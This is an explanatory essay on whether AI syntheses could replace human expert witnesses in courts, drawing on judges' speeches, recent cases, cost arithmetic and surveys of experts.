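Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, lectured in Sydney on AI and the courts four days before Lee's oration. Like Lee, he thinks lawyers and judges should embrace AI, and he would also accept judicial decisions made by machines if the parties give fully informed consent. He expects litigants to trust machines once they prove at least as reliable as people, and thinks many may then prefer a cheap or free answer in minutes to waiting months or years for a judge. He cites eBay, which decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. In December 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes that turn only on documents, though a human arbitrator reviews its draft decisions. Vos adds that the courts would need new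 legislation to replace human judges.

Lee agreed with much of this but said that consent "does not, to my mind, quite reach the heart of the problem". He argued that if judging is an essentially human activity, some parts of it must stay human when an arm of government does it, even if both parties would agree to give them up. His objection is about courts, so it doesn't obviously extend to private arbitration, where the parties already choose who decides.

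The two judges are closer on expert evidence than this suggests. Vos thinks machine-made decisions may start with assessing damages for injuries and valuing shares in shareholder disputes. Courts already rely on experts for both, and the expert's figure can come close to deciding the case. Under Lee's model, a judge would sign the judgment, but it could depend largely on a share valuation produced by an AI system.

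Vos says he finds it hardest to draw the line between decisions that machines make and decisions they only assist. AI can advise a judge much faster than the judge can check the advice, and Vos expects that a judge faced with 1,000 decisions would end up approving the machine's recommendations. Judges who order an AI synthesis will usually do so because they lack the specialised knowledge, so they are badly placed to check it. The judge's signature is therefore a weak safeguard by itself, and the parties have to find the mistakes.

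For documents, Lee would treat an AI-generated chronology as the starting point and require a party who wants to depart from it to explain why. If the court gave an AI synthesis the same status, a family that couldn't afford an engineer would in practice have to accept it.

### What Lee has ordered so far

Lee acted on part of the oration within three days, in the McDonald's case that Neilson reported (Lee, 2026, *Rogers v McDonald's Australia Ltd (AI-use)*). Managers at the company's restaurants say their employers didn't pay them for work before and after their rostered shifts. Mediation is due to begin after mid-May 2027, and a ten-week trial is due to start in early 2028. To negotiate sensibly, the managers' lawyers need to know who worked which shifts, in which job and for what pay. The employers hold that information in many places and forms, and counsel told Lee that collating such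 records in earlier cases had involved "vast" expenditure.

Justice Lee ordered the parties to confer by 6 November, with the help of technology experts, on whether AI could analyse the pay data, prepare chronologies and summaries, and manage documents more generally. They then had to give him a report or draft protocol setting out how they proposed to do this. He also told them to consult the Federal Court of Australia's practice note on generative AI where necessary.

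Lee required the parties to consider AI seriously but did not order them to use it. He left open the technology, the provider and the form of the protocol, because choosing them takes "expertise which the Court does not profess to possess". His order therefore called for consulting more experts. He insisted that any method let people trace its results to the original records, allow some testing and correction, protect confidential material where necessary, and stay under human supervision.

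Two days later he made a very similar order in the Blue Sky case. Clifford Chance's *Australia's Federal Court puts AI to the test* (2026) describes the two decisions as a shift from regulating AI to testing its value, and suggests that courts elsewhere may follow. Clifford Chance acts for the accounting firm EY, one of the respondents in Blue Sky.

*Rogers* tests AI on clerical work rather than expertise. The system matches rosters with time-clock records on a huge scale, and anyone who doubts an entry can check the record. Lee says an important question will be whether the managers did work that the business records don't show. Collating those records can't settle that question by itself. If the exercise succeeds, it will be good evidence that AI can organise a mass of material cheaply and keep the links to its sources intact. Lee's model for expert evidence requires that, but it also requires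 a system that can weigh conflicting studies about clay.

It is too early to know how the parties responded. The next hearing can't take place before 7 December 2026, and the court does not appear to have published a later order in the case.

### Whether the model would save money

The property insolvency case *Jahani v Qiu* gives some idea of how much time and money checking AI output can take. According to *Federal Court rules on cost impacts of AI use* (Carolino, 2026), the plaintiffs used generative AI to extract information from more than 7,500 documents, and their solicitors then reviewed and corrected the summaries by hand. The defendants spot-checked the summaries and still found errors. The plaintiffs admitted the errors but disputed that they mattered, and the defendants said they didn't have time to check the rest before trial. Justice Cheeseman moved the start of the trial from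 September 2026 to February 2027 and ordered the plaintiffs to pay the costs wasted by the delay.

The judge largely blamed the way the plaintiffs had run the exercise, especially their late disclosure of how big it had become, rather than the use of AI. Citing *Rogers*, the judge saw nothing wrong with using AI for a mechanical task if someone verifies the results. The judge also suggested that the defendants use similar technology to speed up their own review.

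Still, at three minutes each, checking all 7,627 summaries against their documents would take about 380 hours. Sampling would be far faster. If the defendants had checked 300 summaries at random and found no errors, they could have been about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%.

Sampling works less well for an AI synthesis because some statements matter much more than others. A synthesis with 200 correct statements and one wrong one would be 99.5% accurate, but the family could lose its case if the wrong one was about how fast gum trees dry out clay.

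It would probably take an engineer to spot that mistake. Vos says the first rule of using AI in the legal process is that nobody should use its work until a human has checked it, so the cost of checking is unavoidable. The family might hire an engineer to read the synthesis and tell their solicitors what to attack. The engineer would charge less than an expert witness but would be more partisan, because an adviser who never gives evidence doesn't owe the court the duty an expert witness does and isn't cross-examined.

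A rough formula shows when the model would pay off. Let *E* be what one side now spends on expert evidence, *C* the cost of checking the synthesis and arguing about it, and *p* the chance that this side ends up paying for expert evidence anyway. The expected cost under the model is *C* + *pE*, which is less than *E* only if

*p* < 1 − *C*/*E*

Suppose that *E* is $40,000 and *C* is $14,000. The model saves money if the chance of needing an expert anyway is below 65%. If arguments about the AI system's sources and instructions cost another $10,000, the threshold drops to 40%. These figures are invented, and the formula slightly understates the model's savings, since an expert who deals with one remaining point should cost less than one who deals with everything. But it also leaves out the cost of the system itself, any extra hearing and any appeal against the early findings.

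Large commercial cases would probably often fail this test. A company facing a $25 million claim will nearly always find a genuine controversy in an unfavourable synthesis, and it can afford to argue about the AI system at length. Lee recorded that four respondents in the Blue Sky case had together spent $8.2 million on legal costs before filing any evidence. Litigants who spend that much are unlikely to accept an unfavourable summary to save an economist's fee.

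Much of the saving would also come from deciding the facts first, which a court can do without AI. Two engineers working from the same planting date will have much less to disagree about. It is fairer to compare an AI synthesis with a human expert who works from the judge's findings, and in that comparison the AI system saves only the expert's fee, less the cost of checking the synthesis.

It has also been hard to prove that AI makes lawyers cheaper. The English barrister Matthew Lee (2026) describes two attempts in *AI and Legal Costs*. The Patents Court in England was asked to cut a defendant's budget for disclosing documents because AI should make the work cheaper, but it declined. In October 2026, the losing side in a US case argued that its opponents' fees should be lower because their lawyers had used AI, but a federal appeals court found no evidence to support this. Both attempts failed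 for lack of proof, so neither ruling shows that AI doesn't save money.

His third case is more encouraging. Two tenants in their seventies, who could neither get legal aid nor afford legal advice, borrowed £1,488 for a year's subscription to an AI legal research tool. They won their appeal against a possession order, and the High Court let them recover the price of the subscription from their landlord. The appeal turned on a few words in a tenancy agreement, so the tool helped with law, not engineering. But the tenants couldn't have hired a lawyer instead.

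The family with the cracked walls may be in a similar position. If they can't afford an engineer, they spend nothing on expert evidence now, so Lee's model can't save them money. It could give them specialist help they would otherwise go without, but they would have nobody to tell them when the AI system got the engineering wrong.

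## The case for changing how human experts are used

A court can decide the facts before the experts write anything, with or without an AI system. Many judges who share Justice Lee's complaints would make that change but keep the experts. They think courts get poor value from experts because of how and when lawyers use them, and that better procedure can fix this. Their main methods are concurrent evidence, single joint experts, court-appointed experts and referees. Courts have used all of these in real cases, so there is a record to judge them by, which Lee's AI system lacks.

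### Where the reformers put the blame

Lord Justice Birss, the deputy head of civil justice in England and Wales, explained the excess in a speech to expert witnesses, *Expert Witnesses – Vital Participants in Civil Justice* (2025). The number of people who saw an event tends to limit the evidence about it, but nothing similar limits the supply of opinions. Judges and lawyers also don't know the expert's subject, so they rely on the expert to tell them what is relevant and can't easily tell which parts of a report are unnecessary.

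English courts have a duty to restrict expert evidence to what is "reasonably required to resolve the proceedings". Birss considers it a success that each side now normally calls only one expert per discipline. In one class of mid-sized claims, worth up to £100,000, an expert's report is limited to 20 pages, excluding photographs, plans and attached articles, unless the court allows more. The Expert Witness Institute had raised concerns about that limit, and Birss told its members that "20 pages is a lot".

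Partisan bias is the older complaint. Freckelton, Reddy and Selby surveyed Australian judges about expert evidence in 1999. *Ethics of Expert Evidence* (Millett, 2013) reports that 244 judges responded and 85% had encountered partisan experts. Of those, 40% called it a significant problem for fact-finding in their court, or about a third of all respondents. A quarter of respondents said they encountered bias often. Justice Sperling, who discussed the survey that year, thought that experts in ordinary personal injury cases were "so partisan that their evidence is useless".

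Reformers can draw another argument from the same survey. Rares reports that 35% of the judges named bias as the most serious problem with expert evidence, but another 35% named the way the evidence was presented or tested. That second 35% comprised 14% who blamed poor questioning by the expert's own side, 11% poor cross-examination and 10% the experts' difficult language. So most of that group were complaining about lawyers. These are judges' impressions, from before most of the reforms described here.

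Rares also supports Lee's claim that expert disputes are often really about the assumptions, and he suggests a simple remedy, which is to ask the experts whether they would agree if they accepted the other side's assumptions. He says nobody asked this in his years as a barrister. Instead, the experts argued about the assumptions, though they had no first-hand knowledge of the facts. In one copyright case, *APRA v Monster Communications*, the experts met and found that each accepted everything the other had said, given the other's assumptions. This ended their role and left only a dispute about ordinary facts.

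### Concurrent evidence

Australian tribunals and courts developed the hot tub. Justice Lockhart was instrumental in introducing it as president of the Trade Practices Tribunal, and Justice Rogers used it in an insurance case in 1985. In a passage quoted by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the Australian Law Reform Commission later recommended that courts encourage evidence "in a panel format" wherever appropriate.

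In the usual version, the experts hold their conclave after each has written a report. At trial they sit together and share a microphone. Each explains the main issues and comments on the others' evidence. The barristers then take the disputed topics one at a time, and a barrister who gets an unhelpful answer can ask their own client's expert what is wrong with it. Bluffing is therefore risky, because another expert is there to challenge it. Under the English rule, the judge may start the questioning and may finish by summarising each expert's position and asking them to confirm it.

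Some of the reported time savings are very large. Rares describes a valuation case in which two valuers put an easement, a right over land, at $20 million to $30 million and two others at little more than $1 million. All four finished in a day and a quarter, and he thought ordinary cross-examination would probably have taken well over six days. In a paper published by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2005), its president, Justice Garry Downes, said a dispute over the name of the Coonawarra wine region took five weeks instead of an estimated six months. Sixteen experts on a plan to import eight Asian elephants finished in four days. But the savings in the valuation and wine cases depend on estimates of how long the usual process would have taken, and these were large disputes with many experts.

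The tribunal's own study is a better guide to ordinary cases. The tribunal reviewed government decisions, and its staff in New South Wales examined close to 200 cases to see whether concurrent evidence would suit them. The tribunal used it at the hearing in almost 50. All but one of the cases concerned workers' compensation or veterans' entitlements and turned on medical evidence. The researchers recorded statistics and collected the opinions of tribunal members, lawyers and experts. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2006) reported that the method had significant benefits for decision-making, that people were generally satisfied with it, and that it did not adversely affect hearing length "in most cases".

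This is a much more modest claim than a reduction from six months to five weeks. With one doctor on each side, there may not be much hearing time to save. The tribunal also chose cases that seemed suitable, so the study can't show what would happen if every court used the method in every case. Participants' satisfaction isn't evidence that the decisions were more often right.

England tested the idea in a Manchester pilot from 2010, which Professor Hazel Genn of University College London monitored. By the time of her interim report in January 2012, the parties in some 18 cases had agreed to use the procedure, but only three had used it at trial, according to HSF Kramer's *Concurrent expert evidence* (2012). Most of the others had settled. Genn relied on questionnaires from the people involved in those three cases and admitted that this was too little evidence for solid conclusions. The details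 below come from *The heat is on* (Pamplin, 2012), an account by the editor of a register of expert witnesses.

| Dispute | Effect on time | Effect on the parties' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether vehicles were fit for purpose | The claimant's solicitor thought it saved time | The same solicitor saw a saving, but most participants saw none |
| What damaged a cargo in transit | The parties' lawyers all thought it saved some trial time | Only one participant saw a significant saving |
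| Where a property boundary ran | The judge thought it saved up to half the court time | Neither the judge nor the losing side's lawyers saw a saving |

One of the surveyors in the boundary case told Pamplin that he had returned a questionnaire, but it never reached the interim report, a loss that matters in a sample of three trials. He thought the session had taken less than half the usual time and so had saved money.

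The participants also disagreed about rigour. HSF Kramer says that barristers generally thought the method tested the evidence less thoroughly than cross-examination, while Pamplin says that only a small minority of all respondents thought so. Barristers have an interest in cross-examination, but they also know best what it can expose. The hot tub may make honest experts less combative. But the pilot can't settle the disagreement about rigour for the cases where it matters most, because its guidelines advised against the procedure where an expert's credibility or independence was in doubt. Judge Waksman, who ran the pilot, agreed that those cases still needed traditional cross-examination.

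England adopted the procedure in April 2013. In *Concurrent Expert Evidence*, Jackson (2016), the judge who had proposed the pilot, reported a straw poll of one large set of construction barristers. Of the 15 who replied, seven favoured the procedure, three were hostile, four expressed no view on its merits and one had forgotten it existed. Jackson also found that most of the judges and lawyers who were hostile to it had never tried it. Many Australian lawyers had limited experience of it too. KordaMentha's *Concurrent Evidence Practices Survey* (2021), carried out with the Australian Bar Association, found that over 60% of participants had been involved in fewer than ten instances, although a similar share had more than 15 years' experience in their roles.

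The economist Henry Ergas feared that when experts give evidence together in a "hot tub", the more confident one would dominate, whatever the merits of the analysis. Justice Davies of Queensland thought that a judge could still be left with two well-qualified experts whose evidence nobody had undermined, and that the parties would audition experts for their performance. Rares answers that these fears have not come true in practice, and that joint reports often show experts agreeing on critical points even when this defeats one side's case. Such agreement is decent evidence of independence, but it doesn't address the concern about auditions, since the solicitors have chosen both experts before the two meet.

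### Single joint experts

Hiring one expert for both sides goes much further. There is one fee, one report and no opposing expert, and the expert has no single client to please. The New South Wales Law Reform Commission made single experts central to its 2005 report on expert witnesses. Sperling, who worked on that report after retiring as a judge, explained the appeal with one of his own cases. A patient said a surgeon had left a radioactive substance in the patient's lungs. Two experts looked at the same X-ray. One said the substance was obviously there, and the other said it showed only normal variation. Sperling asked what a judge is supposed to do with such conflicting evidence.

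Garry Downes replied in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal paper that the judge should certainly not ask a single expert to decide. That expert could have been either of the two who gave evidence, so the choice of expert would decide the case. After 32 years as a barrister, he believed experts very rarely mould their evidence to suit whoever pays them, and that it is obvious when they do. He thought most disagreement was honest. The experts' field may have an unresolved controversy, or they may belong to different schools of thought. They may have had different careers, as with the elephant experts, some of whom had worked in zoos and others in the wild. They may start from different assumed facts, or apply the same knowledge to the same facts and reach different conclusions.

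Suppose that 70% of radiologists would say the X-ray was normal and 30% would see the substance. A single joint expert picked at random would give the minority view in 30% of cases, and the judge would have no way of knowing that most radiologists disagreed. Two experts picked at random would disagree in 42% of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), which would at least warn the judge that the X-ray was hard to read. But parties don't pick their experts at random. Rares repeats a story from the nineteenth-century judge Sir George Jessel, who as counsel had a case in which his solicitor consulted 68 experts before finding a favourable one. If both sides search long enough, the judge will nearly always hear one expert for each view and will think that the profession is evenly divided, even though the split is 70 to 30.

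A single expert suits questions with one answer that is easy to check. Garry Downes gave the example of background noise at a building site, which an expert can measure with an instrument. But he added that someone still has to choose when and where to measure, and that the parties usually care more about how noisy the finished development will be. He acknowledged reports from England and Australia that single experts were working well, which did not surprise him because the evidence is bound to be efficient. However, he pointed out that the court has nothing to test a single expert's evidence against.

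Using a joint expert cuts cost and delay at the stage Lee cares about, before the reports exist. It also removes the pressure to please a single paying client, though not the expert's own leanings. The savings shrink if each side hires a private adviser to look for mistakes in the joint expert's report, and a party with a lot at stake has strong reason to do so.

### Court-appointed experts and referees

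The parties still have to agree on a single joint expert, whereas neither side controls the choice if the court makes the appointment. The American scholar John Henry Wigmore wanted experts to come to court uncommitted to either party, and appointment by the judge is the obvious way to achieve that. Jessel observed in 1876 that courts had sometimes done this, but said that finding an unbiased expert was "very difficult." A judge who doesn't know the subject is also poorly equipped to choose between candidates from rival schools of thought.

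A court-appointed expert is still a witness, whose opinion the judge must weigh with the rest of the evidence. A referee resolves more of the technical dispute, so the parties needn't put all of it before the judge. This can save fees and court time, and it suits technical facts that someone has to investigate, such as the depth of a footing. But the court may vary or reject the referee's report, so a party who dislikes the findings can contest them in court, and then pays for both the reference and the challenge.

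Neither device has been evaluated the way the hot tub has, partly because courts have used them so little. The NSW Bar Association's *Scientific Expert Evidence* (2025), a notice for a talk on which Lee was to comment, says that the law has long provided for both and calls it surprising that courts don't commonly use them. It also says that Australian judges are increasingly willing to appoint referees. In August 2026, Lee was inclined to send the specialist questions in the Blue Sky case to referees, which fits that trend.

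Court-appointed experts are probably neglected partly because lawyers don't ask for them. Jackson reports an Australian barrister's complaint that concurrent evidence makes advocates lose control over an important part of their case. They lose far more control when the court picks the expert. A solicitor with a strong case might accept that, but one with a weak case would rather choose the witness.

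### Whether the experts can meet sooner

Lee's objection to these reforms, as Taylor reports it, is that they often identify the problems only after the parties have paid for expensive reports. The reformers' own examples of concurrent evidence support him. Rares says that the experts usually confer "after each expert has prepared their evidence". In his valuation case, the reports made a pile over a metre high, and the experts then agreed fully on most subjects apart from the valuations themselves. Rares presents this as a success, and it was for the court, but the parties had already paid for the reports, much of which only established that they had no dispute. The judge in the Manchester boundary case also pointed out that the parties had already incurred the costs by the time the hot tub halved the court's time.

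The saving in court time matters. Jackson calls the trial the most expensive part of a case, and a judge who finishes four days early can hear another claim, which addresses Lee's complaint about the queue. But a hot tub saves trial time only in cases that reach trial. Of the 18 or so Manchester cases in which the parties agreed to use it, only three had reached trial when Genn reported. The procedure may still have helped people to prepare in the cases that settled.

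The natural reply is to hold the meeting earlier. In the case of the cracked walls, the two engineers could inspect the house together and meet before either wrote a report. They would soon find that they differed only on the planting date. The judge could then decide the date, and one short report might be enough. If the judge couldn't decide it early, the court could order both engineers to give opinions assuming each side's date in turn, which is Rares's remedy applied before the money is spent.

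Experts can hold a joint meeting before they finish their reports, and in some courts they do. The best-known Australian example is Queensland's Planning and Environment Court, which hears disputes over land development. Its experts ordinarily meet and write a joint report, then address what remains in dispute in their individual reports. There seem to be no published figures comparing its costs with those of courts where individual reports come first. Lee has used parts of this approach himself. In the Lehrmann case he directed a joint meeting when only one side had a lip-reader's report, and in *McNickle* the early answer he had urged on the scientific question saved a great deal of money. The saving is a judge's account of one case, but it supports changing the order of events.

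An early meeting has drawbacks. The engineers can't say anything useful until they have read the documents and seen the house, so it doesn't remove all the preparation. Solicitors will worry that their expert might concede a point before understanding why it matters, and may spend more on briefing beforehand. The judge also has to learn enough about the dispute, months before trial, to know which questions to ask. The first case management conference is an obvious occasion for England's construction judges to do this, and the Judiciary of England and Wales' *The Technology and Construction Court Guide* (2026) provides a checklist for it. Jackson says that preparing for a hot tub is also more work for the judge, but that the judge will have to master the evidence sooner or later. That is less true of an early meeting, because the case may settle before the judge needs to master the evidence.

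On this question Lee and the reformers are closer than his talk of an endangered species suggests. Lee said in the oration that the aim is "to identify more precisely" what courts need experts to do, and a judge who orders an early meeting is doing that. They differ over how much more they expect from procedure. The Federal Court of Australia is still adjusting its procedures, and in March 2026 it invited feedback on standard directions for patent cases that it had launched a year earlier. In England, the Civil Justice Council agreed in 2025 to review its 2014 guidance on instructing experts. Birss, who had suggested the review, told the experts that despite everyone's best efforts their evidence still took up time and cost "very often more than is sensible".

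## The case that courts will still need human experts

The reformers want experts to write less and meet sooner, but they still expect to need them. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who is keener on AI than most judges, expects the same. On 19 June 2026, while Master of the Rolls, he gave the opening keynote at the annual conference of the Expert Witness Institute, a British membership body for experts. *EWI Annual Conference 2026* (Mitra, 2026) reports that he did not expect AI to reduce opportunities for expert witnesses, because it had already significantly increased the number of cases reaching the courts. The Law Society Gazette quotes him as expecting "rather the reverse".

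This is nearly the opposite of Lee's warning, and it comes from a judge who would let machines decide cases if the parties agreed. But Vos was speaking to people who earn money from expert evidence, and neither account gives figures for the rise.

### Whether more cases mean more work for experts

Courts are busier, but the extra claims probably won't create much work for experts. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports 571,250 new claims in England and Wales between April and June 2026, up 11% on a year earlier and the most in any quarter since 2009. The Ministry of Justice thinks the likely cause of the increase is parking on private land. Claims worth less than £500 rose by 21% to 245,000, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the increase. Of the judgments that quarter, 94% were default judgments, which courts generally enter when the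 defendant doesn't respond.

The figure that best supports Vos is the number of defended claims, because a defended claim might need an expert. That number rose by 15% to 82,000, according to the Law Society Gazette (2026). But the number of claims going to trial fell by 10% to 12,000.

New tribunal cases also rose 12% over the same period, with social security appeals up 55% and employment claims by single claimants up 28%, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). AI may well have helped people to write some of these. In May, Lord Briggs, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, warned of an AI-driven "tsunami" in his speech *AI and Civil Justice* (2026). But according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, he expects small to moderate claims from people without lawyers, who are unlikely to be able to afford experts. The ministry's figures don't measure how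 many claims AI helped to write. Employment judges describe its contribution to the complexity of claims as anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

So Vos is right that there are more cases, but the figures don't establish that AI caused the rise or that the new cases need experts. Demand for experts depends on three numbers:

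expert instructions = disputes × share of disputes that use experts × experts per dispute

Suppose there are 100,000 disputes a year and 10% of them use two experts each. That makes 20,000 expert instructions. If AI adds 30,000 small claims that use no experts, there are still 20,000 instructions. If judges then order a single joint expert in a quarter of the cases with experts, the total falls to 17,500. In this example, the number of disputes has risen by 30% and the work for experts has fallen by an eighth.

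Vos's speech contains another reason for doubt. He told the experts that clients increasingly ask law firms to confirm advice from AI, for a fraction of the old fee. The same could happen to engineers. The family with the cracked walls, who could never have paid for a full report, might pay an engineer for two hours to check what a chatbot told them. Engineers would then have more clients, as Vos predicts, but might not earn more, and few of these clients would need them in court.

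### What an expert does

A stronger reason to expect human experts to last is that they do more than supply knowledge. The cracked-walls case involves at least six tasks, and AI could take over some of them by synthesizing published engineering knowledge.

| Task | In the case of the cracked walls | Could an AI synthesis do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying general knowledge | How fast gum trees dry out clay | Yes, if someone has written it down |
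| Examining a person, object or site | Looking at the cracks and measuring the footings | No |
| Running tests | Analysing the soil in a laboratory | No |
| Applying knowledge to disputed facts | Deciding how much of the damage the trees caused | Only by going beyond synthesis and giving an opinion |
| Explaining | Showing the judge why a wall cracks where it does | Mostly |
| Answering for the opinion | Signing the report and defending it in court | No |

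Even the first task is harder than it looks, because a lot of professional knowledge is unwritten. Rose (2025), another judge of the UK Supreme Court, discussed *Thwaytes v Sotheby's* in the institute's keynote the year before Vos gave his. The auction house had sold a painting for £44,000 as a copy of Caravaggio's *The Cardsharps*, and the buyer later claimed that Caravaggio had painted it himself. Rose had to decide whether Sotheby's should have spotted that possibility. Some of the experts gave evidence on how auction houses work, including whether Sotheby's should have taken the painting out of its frame for a closer look. An AI system could summarise any manuals, but it would miss what auctioneers know but have never published.

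The same case shows why examination matters. One group of methods relied on the "connoisseur's eye", which comes from years of looking at paintings, and another on scientific analysis. Both require access to the painting, or at least to good images and measurements of it. A synthesis of what scholars have written about Caravaggio's brushwork could not establish whether this canvas has it.

Calculation is the part of testing that software can do most easily. When Libya's sovereign wealth fund sued Goldman Sachs, experts on each side calculated how much profit the bank had made on the disputed trades. An AI system with the data could calculate that too. But the experts also gave opinions on whether the profit was excessive, which depends on what one compares it with.

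There is a good case for using AI to explain expert evidence. Rose says this evidence is becoming more technical, so the expert must explain it to the barristers, the barristers to the judge, and the judge to everyone who reads the judgment. A chatbot that can explain the same point ten times could help all of them. Judges may find this useful even when they would never accept an AI system's opinion.

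The last task is answering for the opinion. Vos told the conference that an expert whose opinion is inaccurate or unreliable is likely to be liable in negligence, whether or not they used AI. James McCreath, a barrister quoted by the surveyors' professional body RICS, told experts that they could let AI write a first draft of complicated facts but still had to verify everything themselves, since judges want the expert's own view.

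In the English family court case *Cornwall Council v M*, an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to help produce a parenting assessment and assessments of relatives or friends who might care for the children. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the judge could not give the social worker's report much weight because AI had influenced a significant part of it. The court had wanted the social worker's own view of the family. The ruling concerns one report and doesn't settle whether a better AI system, used more carefully, could help with such assessments.

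Mrs Justice Joanna Smith discussed the case in a speech to expert witnesses on 6 November 2026. She thinks the main danger is "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent", and that the future belongs to experts who understand what AI can and can't do. Sir Keith Lindblom, then the senior president of tribunals, told an earlier institute conference that experts would have to oversee and check the quality of what AI produced, the Law Society Gazette reported. He meant this as reassurance, and said he would not accept a future in which experts merely interpret "the findings of our AI overlords". But an expert who checks an AI's synthesis may need far fewer hours than one who writes a report from scratch, so his prediction is fairly consistent with Lee's warning about the *traditional* expert.

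### The lip-reader in *Lehrmann*

Lee has himself relied on watching an expert at work. In Bruce Lehrmann's defamation case, a lip-reader whom the reports call Mr R had transcribed what he believed Lehrmann and a colleague were saying in silent security footage from a night out. Lehrmann chose not to hire his own lip-reader and tried to have Mr R's report excluded. According to Mondaq, he argued that Mr R had no specialised knowledge, that his opinions were not based on any such knowledge, that the report gave no way to test its accuracy, and that it was unfairly prejudicial.

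Lee rejected all four. Mr R had acquired his knowledge through life experience, which had taught him to pick up dialects and accents, and had worked as a professional forensic lip-reader since 2010. Lee found the report somewhat idiosyncratic in parts, but thought the link between Mr R's skill and his conclusions was "tolerably clear".

A literature review probably could not have replaced this evidence. Lee might have learned from it how often lip-readers make mistakes, or which sounds look alike on the lips, but not what these two people said. So it made sense for him and the barristers to enter the witness box and look at the magnified footage over Mr R's shoulder. They could point to a particular mouth movement and ask Mr R what he saw in it.

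In his 2024 judgment, Lee called Mr R "an impressive and accomplished man" but put no weight on his evidence. Mondaq explains that Lee was mindful of the limits of reading lips from video. Lee also noted that Mr R had seen the man in the footage as "enticing" the woman to drink everything on the table, and that this impression might have affected the transcript. Having watched the footage closely many times, Lee considered himself just as able to judge whether that description was fair.

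The court therefore found Mr R's skill real enough to admit his evidence, but the judge didn't end up needing it. In the Boral case, Lee similarly thought common sense was enough to assess materiality. Experts who survive competition from AI may still lose work if judges decide that they don't need expert help.

### What surveys of experts show

Two recent surveys of expert witnesses come from organisations with a stake in the profession's future. Bond Solon sells training to expert witnesses, and the Expert Witness Institute represents them. The institute's chief executive says it will use its results partly for advocacy with the government and judiciary.

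Bond Solon's *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025), run with the Law Society Gazette, collected 525 online responses in September. Of the respondents, 71% were in medicine or healthcare. None of the other respondents chose "economist" as their specialism, so the survey is a poor guide to the experts Lee complains about most.

One in five respondents had used AI in their expert work, up from 9.31% a year earlier. Most used it for research, summaries, grammar or calculations. One used it to search for literature in areas they didn't know well, which is close to the job Lee would give the court's system. Another checked the references ChatGPT supplied and found no mistakes, but found several places where it had missed subtle differences. Most respondents (86%) would refuse a job if the solicitor insisted on supplying an AI-generated draft report. AI models have improved a lot since the survey,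 so use is probably higher now, and the experts' opinion of the technology may have changed.

The average fee for writing a report was £238.81 an hour. At that rate, 20 hours' work costs about £4,800, which is a serious sum for the family with the cracked walls but a very small one in a shareholder case like Blue Sky. The average had risen by 25% since 2015, while UK consumer prices had risen by nearly 40%, so experts' rates appear to have fallen in real terms. Bond Solon warns, however, that the two samples of experts aren't directly comparable. If courts were desperate for experts, one would expect real rates to have risen.

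*Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a broader study that the institute commissioned. The researchers combined public data, a survey and the institute's records, and estimated that 31,000 people in the UK do expert witness work, 7,500 of them regularly. Only 12% do no other work, and nearly half earn at least £50,000 a year as expert witnesses. More than 60% of respondents work as single joint experts, so one of the reforms that reduce the number of experts per dispute is already common.

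About 39% of these experts are already 65 or older, and another 30% are between 55 and 64, so most of the current workforce will be past 65 by 2036. People often start this work late in their careers, so replacements may arrive, but the institute worries that solicitors keep instructing the same experts. Difficulty getting paid doesn't help recruitment either. In a 2025 survey by J S Publications, which publishes a register of experts, 27% of respondents had gone to court over unpaid fees in the previous five years. Courts could run short of experts even if AI doesn't reduce demand for them.

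### How much depends on the kind of case

Economists and accountants are, in principle, the experts most threatened by AI, because they work mainly with data that a computer can already read. Yet demand for them is growing in collective actions, a kind of class action that Rose says is on the rise in the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal. These cases are typically about a cartel that raised prices. They can involve hundreds of claimants and tens of thousands of transactions, so the parties can't call every company's head of purchasing as a witness. They ask economists to build a statistical model from the companies' sales records and isolate the price movements that the cartel caused.

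These actions had more than 750 million members by the end of 2025, 80 million more than a year earlier, according to Legal Futures' *UK class actions have three-quarters of a billion members* (2026). That is over ten times the UK's population, because one shopper can belong to many actions. Membership is a poor guide to how many economists the tribunal needs, since one model can cover millions of shoppers. Rose also thinks judges may have to choose between the experts' methods early, so that the parties don't pay for two completely different analyses and discard one at the end. So even here, the number of cases could grow faster than the work in each. But the sums at stake are large enough that neither side is likely to go without an economist to save the fee.

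Valuation disputes vary more in how well AI could handle them. An AI system could estimate the value of a listed company reasonably well from its published accounts. It would have more trouble with a family business whose best customer is the owner's brother-in-law, or a house that smells of damp, unless somebody had already recorded those facts.

In personal injury cases, a doctor usually has to examine the claimant. A synthesis can show how long whiplash normally lasts, but not how far a particular claimant can turn her neck. The law also protects some of this work in England and Wales, where the Civil Liability Act 2018 stops insurers and lawyers from settling whiplash claims without medical evidence. Doctors are the largest group in the institute's study, making up 40% of experts. Hilborne suggests that high-volume whiplash work explains most of the 29% of experts who take on more than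 100 jobs a year.

The immediate problem for medical experts is a shortage of claims. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) records 10,000 personal injury claims in the county courts between October and December 2025, down 37% on a year earlier. Many injury claims settle before reaching court, so this figure understates the work available to doctors, but the fall is still large, and it is in the kind of case that uses the most experts.

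Criminal jury trials are the hardest to fit into Lee's model, which he proposed for civil litigation. The model depends on a judge deciding the facts first and then asking for specialised knowledge. A jury normally decides everything together at the end of the trial and gives no reasons. The judge could have an AI system prepare a synthesis for each version of the facts, but the jurors would then have to apply the synthesis to a bloodstain or a bullet casing themselves.

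The prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a defence expert can succeed without persuading the jury that the prosecution's expert is wrong. If 30% of competent pathologists would read the evidence differently, that disagreement may be the whole defence. A synthesis that reports the disagreement might even help a defendant who can't find an expert from the minority, but a poor one would present the majority view as settled.

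Lee admitted Mr R's transcript partly because he trusted himself "to separate the wheat from the chaff". A judge with a jury has to ask whether twelve people without legal training could do the same, and has good reason to want a human expert whom both sides can question in front of the jurors. About a third of Bond Solon's respondents, 174 of 525, work in the criminal courts. Even if Lee's model succeeded in every civil court, experts who give evidence to juries would do much the same job as they do now.

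## How reliable AI is on specialist questions

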